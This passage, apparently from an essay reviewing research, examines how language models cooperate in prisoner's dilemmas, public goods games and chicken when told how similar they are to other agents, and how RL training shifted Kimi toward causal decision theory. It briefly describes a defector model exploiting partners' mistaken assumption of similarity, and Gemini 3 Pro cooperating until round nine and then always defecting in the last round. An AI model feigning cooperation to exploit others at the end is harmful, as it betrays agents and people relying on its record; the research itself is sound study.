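The bound covers the worst case, in which a single holdout can wipe out the benefit of cooperating, as in the game with ten voters. In other games, partial cooperation still helps. One of the games in the experiment was a three-player public goods game, where each player may put 1 point into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. If I contribute, I give up 1 point and get half a point back, plus another half for each player who joins me. I gain on average when −½ + *b* is positive, so the threshold is again 1/2. With a very large number of players and the same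 growth rate, it would rise only to 2/3.

The models did much worse in this game than in the two-player dilemma, although the threshold was the same. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 percent of the time, and Gemma contributed only at a score of 100 percent. Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Of the five models tested, only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60 percent upward. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50 percent similarity there is only a 25 percent chance that both of the others will follow. That may well be why the models contributed less, but it is not a good reason here, because it also helps if only one of them follows. Wei Dai's game doesn't raise this problem, because only two of the three agents play.

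The remaining games exposed another ambiguity in the score. In chicken, the models usually swerved about 90 percent of the time without a score, and nearly any score made them swerve more. But at a score of zero, Gemini swerved only 70 percent of the time and Gemma never did. Their reasoning was that a completely different driver would do the opposite, so it was safe to drive straight. But "0 percent similar" could also mean that the other driver's choice was unrelated to theirs, in which case driving straight risks a crash.

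### Scores made of noise

In these tests the prompt gave the score without its source. The researchers next told the models where the score came from, naming one of ten sources. Seven were published tests on topics such as expert knowledge, moral dilemmas, personality and attitudes to Newcomb's problem. One was the models' own behavior in the similarity game. The other two were random controls, in which an outside process had tossed a coin or rolled a die for each agent and the score was how often the results matched.

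The source of the match made surprisingly little difference. Gemini and Haiku cooperated when coin tosses matched, much as they did when moral judgments matched. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the controls as noise, and they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the random sequences matched perfectly. Haiku, which had defected at the highest scores when given no explanation of them, now cooperated at high rates when scores were 60 percent or higher.

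Models also overestimate how similar they are to other models. Kundu and colleagues measured how often five models gave the same answers on four of the tests, and separately had each model read another's answers and explanations and judge how similar the two models were. The models usually judged the other model highly similar, even on the test of expert knowledge, where the answers seldom agreed. The judgments also depended more on which model was judging than on which test the answers came from.

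The researchers then had the models play each other with the measured scores. On a scale where 1 is the payoff for universal defection and 2 the payoff for universal cooperation, the average payoff was about 1.7 with scores from the moral and personality tests, 1.4 with scores from the Newcomb's problem test, and 1.02 with scores from the knowledge test. So cooperation was highest with the tests that gave high scores, not with the Newcomb's problem test, which is presumably the best guide of the four to how a model will reason about a copy.

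A lone defector can benefit from this. GPT 5.4 mini agreed with the other models on many moral questions, but it defects whatever the score. Against a model that cooperates because of the score, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. It can do this without hiding anything or intending to exploit anyone, because the other agent has mistakenly assumed that they reason alike.

Other experiments suggest that models at least respond to the right kind of claim. Long and Teplica, in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), found that models changed how much they contributed in a repeated public goods game when told that they were playing against themselves. The models could have been responding to the correlation between the players' choices or showing a kind of loyalty to themselves. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), separated these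 explanations in a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. They therefore seem to care about the correlation and not about whom they share it with, but they are too ready to believe that it exists.

### Whether the choices really vary together

Two runs of the same model are the closest thing in practice to the exact copies in the prisoner's dilemma, but they don't always make the same move. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs given the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating but sample their moves independently.

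Suppose I am one of the copies and know that each of us cooperates with probability 0.7. The other copy will then cooperate with probability 0.7 whichever move I draw, so my move is no evidence about its move. Now suppose instead that I consider every value of this probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. My cooperating then suggests that the probability is high, so the chance that the other copy cooperates is 2/3 if I cooperate and 1/3 if I defect. This difference of 1/3 is enough for an EDT agent to cooperate with the payoffs 5, 0, 6 and 1, but not with the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, where the difference must exceed 1/2. An FDT agent doesn't need this calculation, because it chooses the probability for both copies at once.

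For models that aren't copies of each other, the best data are on how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them repeated for several rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People average about 37 percent in one-shot dilemmas, according to meta-analyses that Affonso cites. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four strongest models in the study all fell between 69 and 71.5 percent.

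Successive models from one developer can still differ widely. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 percent. This is relevant to FDT's difficulty with near-copies, because an agent can't assume that its successor will choose as it does just because the same company trained both.

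Similar rates also don't show that choices depend on each other. The experiments with similarity scores come closer to testing this, because they change what the models have reason to do. Six of the nine models responded by changing their moves in much the same way, while GPT 5.4 mini didn't change its moves at all. This gives some grounds to expect the choices of any two of those six to change together, but no grounds to expect their choices to change with GPT 5.4 mini's.

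An agent might also work out how similar another agent is from its past behavior. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk et al., 2026) reports that agents built on language models reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned their moves well and could see how others had behaved, either toward them or toward the same third parties. The explanation extends the earlier work on agents that predict their own actions. Such an agent isn't certain how it will decide, so as it leans toward cooperating, it increasingly expects the same from any agent that has behaved like it so far. A record of behavior is much harder to fake than a percentage in a prompt, but it helps only if past agreement carries over to the present choice. A lone defector could behave like everyone else until the last round. Gemini 3 Pro did something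 similar in Affonso's ten-round games, cooperating more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten.

### What models think they should do

Researchers can also ask models directly which theory they favor. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some have correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. Another 130 test its attitudes, for example whether it would cooperate with an exact copy that can't observe its choice. In their tests, more capable models tended to give answers more favorable to EDT. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, according to Kundu and colleagues.

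A high EDT score doesn't show that a model follows EDT in particular. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Emery Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. Seventeen of them really measure the model's attitude, and EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of those. Only two clearly separate an EDT agent that updates on what it sees from both FDT and an updateless version of EDT. The score therefore mostly measures whether a model rejects CDT. When researchers directly asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory is correct, each model named FDT 100 times out of 100.

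Such attitudes can change with training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) describes training the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against its own copies. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The model produced 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

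Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer is paired with seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages −0.07. A defecting answer is paired with eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore strengthens defection until every answer defects and scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

The effect spread beyond the games. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and only two changed the other way. Before training, Kimi never said it was irrational to cooperate with a copy of itself; afterwards it said so in 18 of 20 samples. The researchers chose an artificial setup to make the effect easy to find, and they don't know how strong it would be in ordinary training.

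A model's support for a theory is thus weak evidence that the theory is right, since a grading rule can produce that support. Here the rule compared each answer with the others while holding the others fixed, which is how CDT compares acts. A causal theorist can say that Kimi learned to choose correctly, while an evidential theorist will point out that Kimi's copies were earning more before this training began.
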